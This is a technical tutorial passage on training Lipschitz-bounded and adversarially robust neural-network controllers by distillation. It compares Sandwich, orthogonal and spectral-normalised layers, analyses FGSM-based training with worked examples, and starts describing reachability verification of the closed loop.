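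Normalisation guarantees each layer's limit, so a small change is enough to enforce a hard limit L on the whole network: the last layer's factor is set to L divided by the product of the others. For example, if L is 10 and the first two of three layers have factors of 2 and 3, the last layer's factor is 10/6 ≈ 1.67.

### Orthogonal layers

A spectrally normalised matrix preserves the length of vectors in at least one direction and may shrink those in all others. Over several layers, this shrinking can make the network far less steep than the limit allows. An orthogonal matrix avoids the shrinking because it preserves length in every direction.

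The Cayley transform produces such a matrix from any square matrix P:

A = P − Pᵀ

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

where Pᵀ is the transpose of P and I is the identity matrix. If P is a 2 × 2 matrix whose only nonzero entry is 0.5 in the upper right corner, A has the rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and W has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). This is a rotation by about 53 degrees. Because every P gives an orthogonal W, ordinary gradient descent on P can never break the limit. The matrix inverse adds little computation for a controller with a few dozen neurons per layer.

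Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) rescale the columns of a freely trained matrix so that its norm is at most 1, without computing a matrix inverse. Training tends to bring the matrix's stretch close to 1 in all directions.

Orthogonal matrices alone do not solve the problem with |x|, because ReLU sets negative entries to zero and so shortens the vector. *Bridging the Model-Reality Gap with Lipschitz Network Adaptation* (2021) uses an activation function called GroupSort, which sorts the entries instead. Sorting only reorders a vector, so its length stays the same. A network with GroupSort can copy |x| under a limit of 1:

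1. The first layer turns x into (x, −x)/√2.
2. Sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2.
3. The output weights (1, −1)/√2 give |x|.

The paper describes the Lipschitz constant of such a network as exactly 1. The constant is at most 1, but it can be lower if a layer has more outputs than inputs. For example, with output weights of (1, 1)/√2, the same network returns 0 for every x, so its constant is 0.

### Sandwich layers

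Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, developed a layer that applies the limit to two matrices and the activation function between them together:

g(x) = √2·AᵀΨ·σ(√2·Ψ⁻¹B·x + b)

Here σ is an activation function with slopes between 0 and 1, and Ψ is a diagonal matrix with one positive number per neuron. The matrices A and B satisfy AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I, which the Cayley transform can enforce during training. Multiplying the first layer's input and the last layer's output by √L gives a limit of L.

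With A = (1, 1)/√2 and B = (1, −1)/√2 as columns, Ψ = I and b = 0, a ReLU layer becomes

g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|

This is the same two-neuron network for which the layer product gave 2, but the Sandwich construction guarantees the exact constant of 1.

The proof that no Sandwich layer exceeds 1 follows the earlier LipSDP calculation for |x|. Let the input change by d, let a be the resulting change in the activation outputs, and let z = Ψa. The slope constraints, weighted by the squared entries of Ψ, give ‖z‖² ≤ √2·zᵀBd. Therefore

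‖output change‖² = 2‖Aᵀz‖²
= 2‖z‖² − 2‖Bᵀz‖²
≤ 2√2·zᵀBd − 2‖Bᵀz‖²
= ‖d‖² − ‖√2·Bᵀz − d‖²
≤ ‖d‖²

Wang and Manchester proved that their construction covers exactly the networks whose LipSDP-type bound meets the limit. A trained Sandwich network converts back into an ordinary network, so standard verifiers can process it.

| Method | Does it guarantee a chosen L? | Bound on the finished network |
|---|---|---|
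| Two-objective updates | No | The layer product from the last update |
| Weight decay | No | Requires a separate calculation |
| Trainable layer limits with a penalty | No, the bound may settle above L | The product of the layer limits |
| Spectral normalisation | Yes | L, often far above the true constant |
| Orthogonal layers | Yes | L, usually closer to the true constant |
| Sandwich layers | Yes | L, with the widest choice of functions |

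### Four kinds of layer compared

In their pendulum reinforcement-learning experiment, Barbara and colleagues built the Lipschitz-constrained networks only from Sandwich layers. These networks had 21 neurons per layer and the unconstrained ones had 32, so that both had about the same number of trainable parameters. The researchers trained ten networks for each Lipschitz limit. The attack used gradient descent and knowledge of the simulator to find errors that reduced the reward over 50-step windows. The training settings had been tuned for the unconstrained networks, which if anything put the constrained ones at a disadvantage.

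The Pong experiment compared four kinds of layer at limits of 5, 10, 20, 60 and 100, with four networks for each combination and 20 games per network. Game scores range from −21 to 21. The table shows the average score without errors and, in brackets, the steepest slope that a search found. The unconstrained network scored 20.1, with a slope of 738.

| Limit | Spectral normalisation | AOL | Cayley | Sandwich |
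|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −20.2 (1.14) | −18.9 (1.40) | 13.6 (4.56) | 17.5 (4.16) |
| 10 | −19.4 (2.78) | −16.9 (2.95) | 17.8 (8.99) | 19.5 (6.90) |
| 20 | −18.7 (6.05) | −9.3 (7.62) | 20.0 (16.6) | 20.2 (12.4) |
| 60 | 1.2 (24.7) | 1.3 (15.3) | 20.6 (34.8) | 20.6 (28.0) |
| 100 | 14.8 (42.4) | 8.9 (17.4) | 20.4 (47.0) | 20.2 (42.5) |

Networks with spectral normalisation and a Lipschitz limit of 20 lost nearly every point, while Sandwich networks with a limit of 10 won by 19.5 points on average (19.6 in the paper's text). Spectral normalisation restricted its networks to slopes of about 6, and evidently to functions that make poor controllers.

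Robustness could be measured only for networks that won when no error was added. The next table gives the smallest error that made these networks lose under random noise, an attack limited in the Euclidean norm, and an attack limited in the maximum norm. Larger numbers mean a more robust network. The attacker looked for the largest change in output at each step because Pong has no gradients it could use to plan ahead.

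| Limit | Spectral normalisation | AOL | Cayley | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7 / 19.5 / 0.38 (ordinary network) | | | |
| 5 | – | – | 23.7 / 106 / 1.52 | 33.4 / 183 / 2.01 |
| 10 | – | – | 28.7 / 154 / 1.59 | 35.0 / over 200 / 2.08 |
| 20 | – | – | 23.1 / 129 / 1.36 | 30.8 / 99 / 1.53 |
| 60 | 15.0 / 9.8 / 0.21 | 12.4 / 19.2 / 0.52 | 20.9 / 67 / 0.98 | 23.9 / 58 / 0.94 |
| 100 | 21.5 / 21.3 / 0.49 | 23.6 / 42.3 / 1.20 | 17.1 / 54 / 0.76 | 20.1 / 43 / 0.63 |

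At a limit of 10, the Cayley networks had the tighter bound, with a measured slope at 90% of the limit compared with 69% for the Sandwich networks, but the Sandwich networks were more robust to all three kinds of error. Being nearly as steep as the limit allows is not an advantage in itself, but a tight bound usually indicates that the construction excludes few useful functions. Here the Sandwich layers exclude fewer despite their looser bound, because each Cayley layer must have a norm of exactly 1. Barbara and colleagues think the Sandwich layers' greater freedom let training find networks that were both smooth and good at the game.

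The measured slope does not reliably predict robustness either. At limits of 20 and above, the Cayley networks were steeper than the Sandwich networks but withstood larger Euclidean attacks. The spectrally normalised networks with a limit of 60 were about 30 times less steep than the unconstrained ones, but they lost under attacks half as large. They won by only 1.2 points without an attack, so a few bad decisions were enough to make them lose.

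A Pong network also chooses between a few paddle movements, so an attacker has to change which movement gets the highest output. How hard that is depends on the gap between the outputs as well as the slope. Doubling all outputs doubles both the Lipschitz constant and the gap, so it takes the same input error to change the preferred movement. When a controller outputs a force or a steering angle, the slope affects the action more directly.

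### Limits that depend on the state

A controller may need to react sharply near an obstacle and gently elsewhere, which a single limit for all states does not reflect. Song, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *LipsNet*, proposed a network for reinforcement learning that adjusts its Lipschitz constant to preserve control performance. It relies on gradient normalisation, which in its simplest form computes

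u(x) = K(x)·f(x) / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ε)

where f is an ordinary network with one output, ∇f(x) is its gradient, K(x) is the limit wanted at state x, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Where f is a straight line and K is constant, u has a slope of about K.

This simple form does not guarantee a Lipschitz limit where the slope of f changes. Let f(x) be x below 1 and 2x − 1 above 1, with K = 1. The output is 1 just below x = 1 and 0.5 just above it. Because the output jumps over an arbitrarily small change in x, it has no finite Lipschitz constant there, so K(x) alone cannot support a safety proof. In experiments, LipsNet gave much smoother control inputs than an ordinary network. Wu and colleagues preferred layer limits because these do not require the network's slopes at every state. They also call their own network LipsNet.

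Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LipsNet++*, attribute fluctuating control inputs to both noisy measurements and steep controllers, and treat the two causes separately. A filter layer learns which frequencies in the measurements carry information and damps the rest. Training then penalizes the slopes of the controller layer that follows, to keep it smooth. The researchers report the best noise robustness and smoothness to date, in simulation and on real systems. The penalty lowers the Lipschitz constant but does not guarantee any particular value. The filter also needs past measurements to separate frequencies, so a verifier has to track these along with the plant's current state. Any delay from the filter can make an unstable plant harder to control.

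### Does pruning lower the constant?

Pruning sets individual weights to zero, usually to make a network smaller. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) proves that pruning never raises one particular Lipschitz bound. The bound multiplies together one number per layer, which is the smaller of the weight matrix's Frobenius norm and the square root of the product of its largest column sum and largest row sum, where the sums use the entries' absolute values. Setting an entry to zero cannot raise either quantity, so it cannot raise the bound.

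The title claims more than this theorem proves, because the true constant can rise while the bound falls. The network

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.9·ReLU(x)

has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1. Pruning the smaller output weight, −0.9, leaves ReLU(x), with a constant of 1. Meanwhile the bound falls from 1.90 to 1.41. Even the spectral norm of a single matrix can rise. For the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) it is 1.41, and replacing −1 with 0 raises it to 1.62.

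Pedley and colleagues also pruned networks gradually during reinforcement learning on three simulated robots. They selected the pruning level with the best average of normal reward and reward under attack. For the method that removes the smallest weights, this level was 30% on Hopper, 70% on Walker2D and 90% on HalfCheetah. Average reward under attack was 23% to 26% higher than for unpruned networks with the same robust training. The paper's text instead gives 30–50% for Walker2D and 50–70% for HalfCheetah, so the best level is uncertain.

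The gains also varied between training runs. On Walker2D, the worst run with this method earned about half the unpruned baseline's reward, averaged over the attacks. For distillation, pruning is therefore best treated as a way to shrink the student, after which its Lipschitz bound needs to be recalculated and the closed loop retested.

### Choosing the target

To find the best limit, one has to train several students and compare them:

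1. Train a student by direct distillation. Compute its Lipschitz bound and run the closed loop with it.
2. Find the smallest constant that can stabilise the plant, as in the earlier calculation for linear plants.
3. Choose several limits between these two numbers, each about half the one before. Train students for each limit on the same states, preferably with Sandwich or orthogonal layers and from several random starting weights.
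4. For each student, record the largest copying error, the closed-loop cost with and without measurement errors, and the computed bound.
5. Plot these against the limit, and train more students where the cost is lowest.

The one-state plant x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t) gives an example of such a plot. Suppose the teacher is u = −1.8x, which is too steep. On states between −1 and 1, the best copy with a limit k below 1.8 is u = −kx. The last column assumes that an attacker chooses measurement errors of up to 0.1 and outside pushes of up to 0.05.

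| Limit | Largest copying error | Steps to reduce a deviation to a tenth | Offset from a constant push of 0.05 | Worst state error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 5 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 22 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | never | grows without limit | grows without limit |

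Each reduction of the limit raises the copying error, but the worst state error falls until the limit reaches 1.2. The perfect copy has more than three times the state error of the best student. Choosing a student by copying error alone would therefore keep the teacher's flaw.

The curve is also flat near its lowest point, so reducing the Lipschitz constant from 1.2 to 0.9 raises the error only slightly. This is useful when a verifier can finish its proof only with a smaller constant. The error almost triples, however, between 0.6 and 0.3.

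### Signs that the limit is too low

*Sluggish control.* The plant returns to its target slowly even with perfect measurements, as in the row for 0.3. Fan and colleagues' car turned more slowly with the student whose bound was 13.1 and passed closer to the obstacle. The slow turn could have been dangerous with a wider obstacle.

The plant can settle at a steady offset from its target because the student reacts too weakly to a constant disturbance. A student can also cause an offset by returning the wrong control input at the target state. If the correct input there is zero, subtracting the network's output at that state fixes the second problem but not the first. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* uses this correction, which leaves the Lipschitz bound unchanged.

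*Loss of stability.* On the one-state plant, a student that is too weak lets the state drift out of the safe region on one side, and it needs a higher Lipschitz limit. A student that is too steep makes the state jump from side to side by growing amounts until it leaves the region, and it needs a lower limit. The difference is less clear on plants that oscillate by themselves, such as the Van der Pol oscillator, so it is safer to test one student with a limit above the current one and another with a limit below it.

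Poor training can produce the same symptoms. Comparing the student's copying error with its lower bound, (Δ − L·d)/2, helps to tell the causes apart. For the limit of 0.6 in the table, the teacher's outputs at −1 and 1 differ by 3.6, so the error must be at least (3.6 − 0.6·2)/2 = 1.2. The student's error is exactly 1.2, so more training cannot reduce it. If a student's error is far above the bound, it may need more training, more states or another kind of layer before it needs a higher limit.

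## Adding adversarial training to distillation

Adversarial training gives the student faulty measurements, chosen to make its copying error as large as possible, and trains it to return the correct control input anyway. This tends to make the student less sensitive to its input near the training states, but it does not guarantee any particular Lipschitz constant. Wang and colleagues combine it with weight decay in the second stage of *Cocktail*. In their simulations, the resulting students withstood attacks much better than directly distilled ones, but the experiments don't show which of the two additions was responsible.

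### How Cocktail trains the student

The teacher is the mixture of experts from the first stage. For each state s that the mixture visits, its control input u serves as the label, and training proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is above a chosen probability p, leave the state as it is (δ = 0).
2. Otherwise, compute the gradient of the squared copying error with respect to the state, and set each entry of δ to +Δ or −Δ, whichever sign the gradient has there.
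3. Adjust the student's weights q to reduce (student(s + δ) − u)² + λ·‖q‖².

Step 2 is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The bound Δ is the largest error allowed in any one reading. The label stays the same when the state is perturbed, so the student learns to output the teacher's action at s when it is given s + δ. The term λ·‖q‖² is weight decay. With p = 0 and λ = 0, the procedure becomes direct distillation.

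### What the attack adds to the loss

Suppose the student has one output. Let r = student(s) − u be its copying error, called the residual, and let g be the gradient of its output with respect to the state. For a small δ,

student(s + δ) − u ≈ r + g·δ

If no entry of δ is larger than Δ, the product g·δ can reach at most Δ·‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. The worst δ shifts the output in the direction in which it is already wrong, so

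worst-case loss ≈ (|r| + Δ·‖g‖₁)²

With a residual of 0.1, a bound of 0.2 and g = (3, 4), the gradient of the squared error is 2r·g = (0.6, 0.8), so FGSM gives δ = (0.2, 0.2). The output shifts by 0.2·3 + 0.2·4 = 1.4, so the error grows from 0.1 to 1.5 and the loss from 0.01 to 2.25. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves that the formula is exact for linear models.

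Multiplying out the square gives

r² + 2Δ·|r|·‖g‖₁ + Δ²·‖g‖₁²

The number ‖g‖₁ is the student's slope at s for errors measured in the maximum norm, so both added terms penalise steepness. The middle term penalises it most where the student copies the teacher poorly. If the attack occurs with probability p, both terms are multiplied by p on average.

The penalty acts only within about Δ of the training states. Elsewhere, the student can be as steep as its weights allow, so its Lipschitz bound still has to be calculated after training.

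### When the attack does not flatten the student

At a state where the student matches the teacher exactly, r is zero and so is the gradient of the squared error. FGSM then leaves the state unchanged and the loss at zero, although the worst-case loss for g = (3, 4) is 1.4² = 1.96. This rarely matters in practice, because a network almost never fits exactly and FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a residual of 0.0001 is enough for a full-sized perturbation. Starting the attack from a random point near s avoids the problem.

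A more serious limitation appears even when the attack always finds the worst error. Take a linear teacher u = −k·s and a student that keeps a fraction b of its gain. The residual is then k·(1 − b)·|s| in size and the slope is b·k, so the average worst-case loss is k² times

(1 − b)²·m₂ + 2Δ·b·(1 − b)·m₁ + Δ²·b²

where m₁ is the average of |s| and m₂ the average of s² over the training states. As long as Δ is at most m₁, the loss is smallest at b = 1, and the student keeps the teacher's full gain. Above that, the best value is

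b = (m₂ − Δ·m₁) / (m₂ − 2Δ·m₁ + Δ²)

until Δ reaches m₂/m₁, where b becomes zero. For states spread evenly between −1 and 1, m₁ is 1/2 and m₂ is 1/3. The table shows how much of the gain the student keeps. The last column is for a smoothness penalty, which adds the largest squared change in the student's own output to the squared copying error.

| Bound Δ | Attack every time | Attack half the time | Smoothness penalty |
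|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 57% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 86% | 48% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 69% | 40% |

Small attacks leave the gain unchanged because they correct a student that reacts too weakly. When the true state is 0.8, the attack on such a student might lower the reading to 0.6. The student then sees 0.6 with the label for 0.8 and learns to react more strongly. The attack lowers the gain only at states within Δ of zero, where it changes the sign of the reading.

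Ribeiro and colleagues prove both kinds of threshold for linear regression. Their condition for a student that always returns zero gives exactly 2/3 here. For models with more parameters than data points, they show that the fit stays exact up to a bound one can calculate from the data.

Adversarial training can therefore preserve a flaw in the teacher. For example, the teacher u = −1.8x is too steep for the one-state plant x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t). A student trained on evenly spread states against errors of up to 0.1 keeps the teacher's full gain of 1.8, although a gain of 1.2 would cut the worst state error by more than two thirds. As the error bound Δ rises, the gain eventually drops abruptly, from 1.8 at Δ = 0.5 to 0.64 at Δ = 0.6.

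The choice of training states matters just as much. Suppose the teacher on the same plant is u = −0.4x, which removes 20% of any deviation per step, and the training states come from its own runs of 100 steps. Most of these states are close to zero, so m₁ is only 0.025 and m₂ is 0.0093. With Δ = 0.1, a linear student keeps 47% of the teacher's gain, or 0.19. This is just below the 0.2 needed to stabilise the plant, so deviations grow. The same attack on evenly spread states would have left the gain at 0.4. A neural network's gain can vary between states, unlike a linear student's, but adversarial training still pushes it down near the target.

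### Teachers that jump

The first-order formula assumes that the student's slope hardly changes within Δ of a training state. This assumption fails near a jump in the teacher's output, and even perfect adversarial training can then leave the student with no finite Lipschitz constant.

Suppose the teacher returns −20 for negative states and 20 for positive ones, the states are evenly spread between −1 and 1, and Δ is 0.2. An exact copy can be wrong by 40 at every state within 0.2 of zero, so its average worst-case loss is 320. The best possible student returns 0 for any reading between −0.2 and 0.2 and copies the teacher elsewhere. It can be wrong by at most 20, but this can happen at every state within 0.4 of zero, so its average worst-case loss is 160.

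This student replaces one jump of 40 with two jumps of 20. A network trained this way would approximate these jumps with two steep ramps, which a layer limit would prevent. If the teacher was steering around an obstacle, the student also drives straight ahead in the middle band, which is the averaging problem described earlier.

### Is the teacher's clean label correct?

When the student receives s + δ, whether it should return the teacher's output for s depends on what caused the difference. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, stress that a measurement error changes what the controller receives but not the plant's true state. The correct control input is therefore the one for s. If a gust of wind has pushed the plant to s + δ, the measurement is right, and the teacher's output for s is the wrong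 label.

The controller often cannot tell these cases apart. Take the one-state plant with the teacher u = −1.2x, and suppose the reading is 0.3:

| True state | Next state with the label for 0.1 (u = −0.12) | Next state with the label for 0.3 (u = −0.36) | Next state with u = −0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.24 | −0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.12 |

When a reading could come from either of two true states, using the wrong state's label gives the same error in both cases, and a compromise halfway between the labels halves that worst error. Adversarial training reaches such compromises by giving the student the same reading with different labels. It does not weight the labels by how likely each true state is or by how much each mistake harms the plant.

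Past measurements can help, because a single faulty reading often does not fit the preceding ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that controllers with a memory of earlier states were more robust than those without. But as with LipsNet++, memory makes the student harder to verify.

The clean label can also be wrong when the true state is known. Suppose the teacher steers a car past a wall 0.1 metres away, which is optimal with perfect measurements. If the measured position may be off by 0.2 metres, a safe controller has to keep further away, but every clean label still follows the narrow path. In the same 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this weakness in a small grid world where the controller is a table of actions with no approximation error. An attacker who shifts the observed position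 by one cell makes the agent run into a trap repeatedly. Smoothing the student while it copies such a teacher doesn't fix the problem, so measurement errors have to be included when choosing or training the teacher.

### Results on three plants

Wang and colleagues compared a student trained by direct distillation with one trained by the full method on each of their three plants, using 500 random initial states. Errors in each reading were 10% to 15% of the limits on the state, or 0.2 to 0.3 for the oscillator. Each cell with three values shows the result without errors, with random errors and under an FGSM attack.

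| Plant | Student | Lipschitz bound | Safe control rate (%) | Control energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | Direct | 20.5 | 98.4 / 98.4 / 95.2 | 94.6 / 383.8 / 837.3 |
| Oscillator | Robust | 7.6 | 98.8 / 98.8 / 98.8 | 86.2 / 98.9 / 132.1 |
| Three-variable plant | Direct | 12.1 | 97.6 / 96.0 / 91.6 | 12.3 / 61.3 / 149.2 |
| Three-variable plant | Robust | 7.1 | 99.0 / 98.8 / 98.2 | 11.8 / 15.5 / 25.7 |
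| Cart-pole | Direct | 126.1 | 99.0 / 96.4 / 92.2 | 29.0 / 31.1 / 30.6 |
| Cart-pole | Robust | 72.5 | 98.6 / 98.4 / 96.0 | 27.7 / 28.1 / 29.1 |

The robust students had Lipschitz bounds 41% to 63% lower than the direct students'. Without errors, the two groups' safe control rates differed by at most 7 runs out of 500, so robustness reduced safety little or not at all. Under attack, the robust students were safe in 18, 33 and 19 more runs on the three plants. Random variation in the initial states alone would produce gaps that large in about 1% of such comparisons for the cart-pole and in less than 0.1% for the other two plants.

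The effect on energy is larger for two of the plants. Under attack, the oscillator's direct student used an average control input of 8.4 per step, out of a maximum of 20, while the robust student used 1.3. The direct student was still safe in 95% of runs, but only by constantly correcting its own reactions to the errors. On the cart-pole, energy hardly differed. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller improvement there to the plant's instability, which is consistent with the minimum slope that any controller needs to stabilize an unstable plant.

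Wang and colleagues also mention that the teacher mixture used only slightly more energy under attack than the robust student, so the direct student's high energy use came mostly from the distillation. Direct distillation apparently made the student steep in places where the teacher was not, and robust distillation avoided this.

A low Lipschitz constant did not guarantee good control. The polynomial expert for the three-variable plant had a constant about a tenth of the robust student's bound, but its safe control rate was about 10 percentage points lower even without errors. Wang and colleagues report, without giving numbers, that the single experts also did much worse than the robust student when errors were present.

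### How far to trust these results

The reported rates for the three-variable plant are higher than its equations allow. The plant follows dx/dt = y + 0.5z², dy/dt = z and dz/dt = u. According to the paper, all three variables must stay between −0.5 and 0.5, and runs may start anywhere in that cube. Because z cannot go below −0.5, y falls by at most 0.5 per second. If y starts positive, x therefore rises by at least y² before it can fall. If y starts at 0.4, x rises by at least 0.16, so every run that also starts with x above 0.34 leaves the cube under any controller.

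Such starts and their counterparts on the opposite side make up at least 5.9% of the cube, which limits the safe control rate to about 94%. The simulations must have used different starts or a different safety check than the paper describes. The comparison between the two students may still hold, but the rates do not apply to the problem as stated.

Another weakness is that both training and testing used FGSM attacks, with a test bound equal to or larger than the training bound. FGSM pushes the student's output further from the teacher's in whichever direction it already deviates, which may not be the direction that harms the plant.

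On the one-state plant, suppose a student u = −1.7x copies the teacher u = −1.8x. The student reacts slightly too weakly, so FGSM moves every reading towards zero. With FGSM errors of size e, the state settles at 1.13e. An attacker who alternates the sign of the error can drive it three times as far, to 3.4e. For a student u = −2x, which reacts slightly too strongly, FGSM finds the worst attack. Whether an FGSM test exposes a weakness can therefore depend on the sign of a small copying error.

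Wang and colleagues used both adversarial training and weight decay for the robust students but neither for the direct students, so weight decay alone could explain the lower Lipschitz bounds. In the linear example, a moderate attack leaves the gain unchanged while any amount of weight decay lowers it.

The energy figures weakly suggest that weight decay was not the only cause. On the oscillator, energy under attack fell by a factor of 6.3, while the bound fell by a factor of 2.7. This could mean adversarial training flattened the student mostly around the states it visits, which the layer product does not measure. It could also mean the layer product is a loose bound.

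Separating the effects requires training four types of student per plant, each several times: one with neither addition, one with each alone and one with both. Wang and colleagues report one student per method and plant, so random variation in training could explain part of the differences. A student with a hard Lipschitz limit would be a useful fifth case.

### Stronger attacks

A multi-step attack takes several small gradient steps from a random starting point near s and moves δ back within its bound after each one. It may find a narrow spike between s and s + δ that FGSM can miss by taking one full-sized step. Each step requires another gradient, which takes little time to compute for a small controller. If the student takes only two or three readings as input, one can evaluate it on a fine grid of possible errors instead of using gradients.

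In reinforcement learning, adding such attacks to training has often failed. Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that it made training unstable or brought no significant improvement under strong attacks. They cite earlier work on Pong in which adversarial training raised the score under attack from −21, the lowest possible, to only −5. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), errors compound along a trajectory, so attacks that are too strong can make the task unsolvable, while the agent learns nothing from attacks that are too weak. Distillation is less prone to this problem because the teacher labels every state. If the attack bound is too large, the student's output becomes too flat instead, as in the linear example.

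Multi-step attacks of this kind still search for the largest copying error at a single state. To find the measurement errors that do the most harm over a whole run, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train a second network to choose them. Its reward is whatever reward the controller loses. Training treats the controller as part of the plant, so it doesn't need the controller's gradients. On two simulated running robots, the strongest earlier attack reduced the reward to less than a tenth of its original value, mostly by making the robots stop, while the learned attacker made them run backwards.

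They then alternated between training the controller and training the attacker. On some of the four simulated tasks, this gave more robust controllers than smoothness penalties did. Combining the two approaches gave the best results. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) describes a later variant for large inputs such as images. This variant first chooses a harmful change in the controller's output, then calculates the measurement error that causes it.

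Even if a learned attacker isn't used during distillation, training one against each finished student gives a harder test than FGSM. If the attacker finds no failures, that doesn't prove the student is robust, because the attacker may have learned poorly.

### Penalising changes in the student's own output

Smoothness penalties compare the student's output at s + δ with its own output at s, rather than with the teacher's label:

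average over sampled states of (student(s) − teacher(s))² + λ·max over δ of (student(s + δ) − student(s))²

To first order, the second term is λ·Δ²·‖g‖₁². It penalises the slope as adversarial training does, but without the term that mixes slope and copying error. An engineer can therefore adjust smoothness through λ without changing Δ. The linear student's gain then falls gradually as the bound increases, as the earlier table shows.

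The gradient of this penalty is zero at δ = 0 for every student, because the output change is smallest there. A plain FGSM step from s would not move, so the search needs a random start or added noise. The robust-training methods reviewed in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) use either noisy gradient steps or a convex relaxation, which replaces the network with simpler bounds. The paper also describes SR2L, which penalises differences between a controller's outputs at neighbouring states.

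Zhang and colleagues justified their 2020 smoothness penalty with a certificate for the loss of reward. The certificate is as loose as the similar ones discussed earlier, but the penalty improved robustness in their experiments. However, the learned attacker later reduced the reward of controllers trained with the penalty further than earlier attacks had. Adversarial smoothing gave little protection in the imitation experiments by Wu and colleagues.

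### Students that a verifier can certify

An attack finds one bad measurement error, so its loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A small upper bound is more useful for a safety proof. One can find an upper bound during training by passing intervals through the network, as in the local Lipschitz calculation, and calculating the loss at the end of the output interval further from the label.

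The two-neuron network for |x| shows the difference. Let the teacher also be |x|, with x = 0.1 and Δ = 0.2. The reading can lie between −0.1 and 0.3, so the largest possible output is 0.3 and the true worst-case loss is 0.2² = 0.04. FGSM gives a loss of 0 because the student fits exactly. The two neurons' outputs are bounded by the intervals [0, 0.3] and [0, 0.1], which add up to [0, 0.4] and give an upper bound on the loss of 0.3² = 0.09.

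*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) combines both kinds of bound with distillation, for image classifiers rather than controllers. The teacher is trained against a 10-step attack. The student learns to classify correctly under a mixture of attack and interval bounds, and to reproduce the teacher's features, which are the values entering its last layer.

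On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the errors could change each colour value by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table compares one student with its teacher. Certified accuracy, measured on the first 500 test images, is the share of images for which a verifier proved that no allowed error changes the network's correct answer.

| Network | Accuracy without errors | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
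|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| Student | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |

The teacher withstood attacks on nearly three quarters of the images, but the verifier could prove almost none of them safe. Adversarial training can therefore produce a network that seems robust but is impractical to verify. The gap may be smaller for controllers, which are usually much smaller than these classifiers, but withstanding attacks is no evidence that a network can be verified.

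Most of the student's certified accuracy came from the interval bounds. The same training without a teacher reached 63.5% on the full test set, and distillation raised this to 64.4%, averaged over six training runs. Distillation also raised accuracy without errors from 79.8% to 81.6%. The teacher's robustness mattered, as a single run with an ordinarily trained teacher reached a certified accuracy of 62.5%, lower than with no teacher.

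De Palma also tested which teacher output to copy when the student receives a perturbed image. With errors of up to 2, copying the teacher's features for the clean image gave slightly higher certified accuracy than copying its features for the perturbed one (64.6% compared with 64.2%). With errors of up to 8, clean features again gave higher certified accuracy, but lower accuracy on clean images. These are single runs with small differences. The results also carry over poorly to control, because a tiny change to an image doesn't change its correct label, while a change in a measured position may require a different control input.

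### Combining attacks with a hard limit

A student with Sandwich or orthogonal layers can also train on attacked measurements. The layers guarantee the global Lipschitz limit, and training on attacks further flattens the student near the training states. Barbara and colleagues leave open whether Lipschitz-bounded networks can supplement or replace adversarial training. For classifiers, De Palma names distillation into Lipschitz-limited networks as future work. At the larger error size on CIFAR-10, a Lipschitz-limited network already has the best certified accuracy, 40.4% compared with 35.5% for the distilled student.

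For a controller, it makes sense to start with the hard limit and add attacks only if the closed loop still fails under measurement errors. The attack bound should match the sensors' tolerance, and the training states should cover the safe region rather than only the teacher's runs. After training, one should compare the student's gain near the target with the minimum the plant needs, because flattening the student's response too much there can make the loop unstable.

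## Verifying the closed loop with reachable sets

At each control step, a reachability verifier computes a set that contains every state the closed loop could be in. The loop meets its specification if these sets avoid all unsafe states and the last one lies inside the target. With some verifiers, the proof succeeds only if the controller's Lipschitz constant is small enough, while other verifiers hardly depend on it.

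### One verification, step by step

Huang and colleagues tested ReachNN on a plant with two state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₂

dx₂/dt = u·x₂² − x₁

The network reads the state every 0.2 seconds, and its output u stays constant until the next reading. In the version of the problem that Huang and colleagues later used for the improved tool ReachNN*, the specification consists of three sets:

| Set | x₁ | x₂ |
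|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Target | 0 to 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.3 |
| Unsafe | 0.3 to 0.8 | −0.1 to 0.4 |

Every run that starts in the initial set must reach the target within 7 seconds, or 35 control steps, without entering the unsafe set. The verifier begins with the initial set as its current set and repeats four steps:

1. Enclose the controller's output. Compute a set that contains u for every state in the current set.
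2. Propagate the plant. For every such u, compute sets that contain all states between this control step and the next. These sets form a flowpipe.
3. Check that the flowpipe does not touch the unsafe set, and whether it lies inside the target.
4. Take the end of the flowpipe as the new current set.

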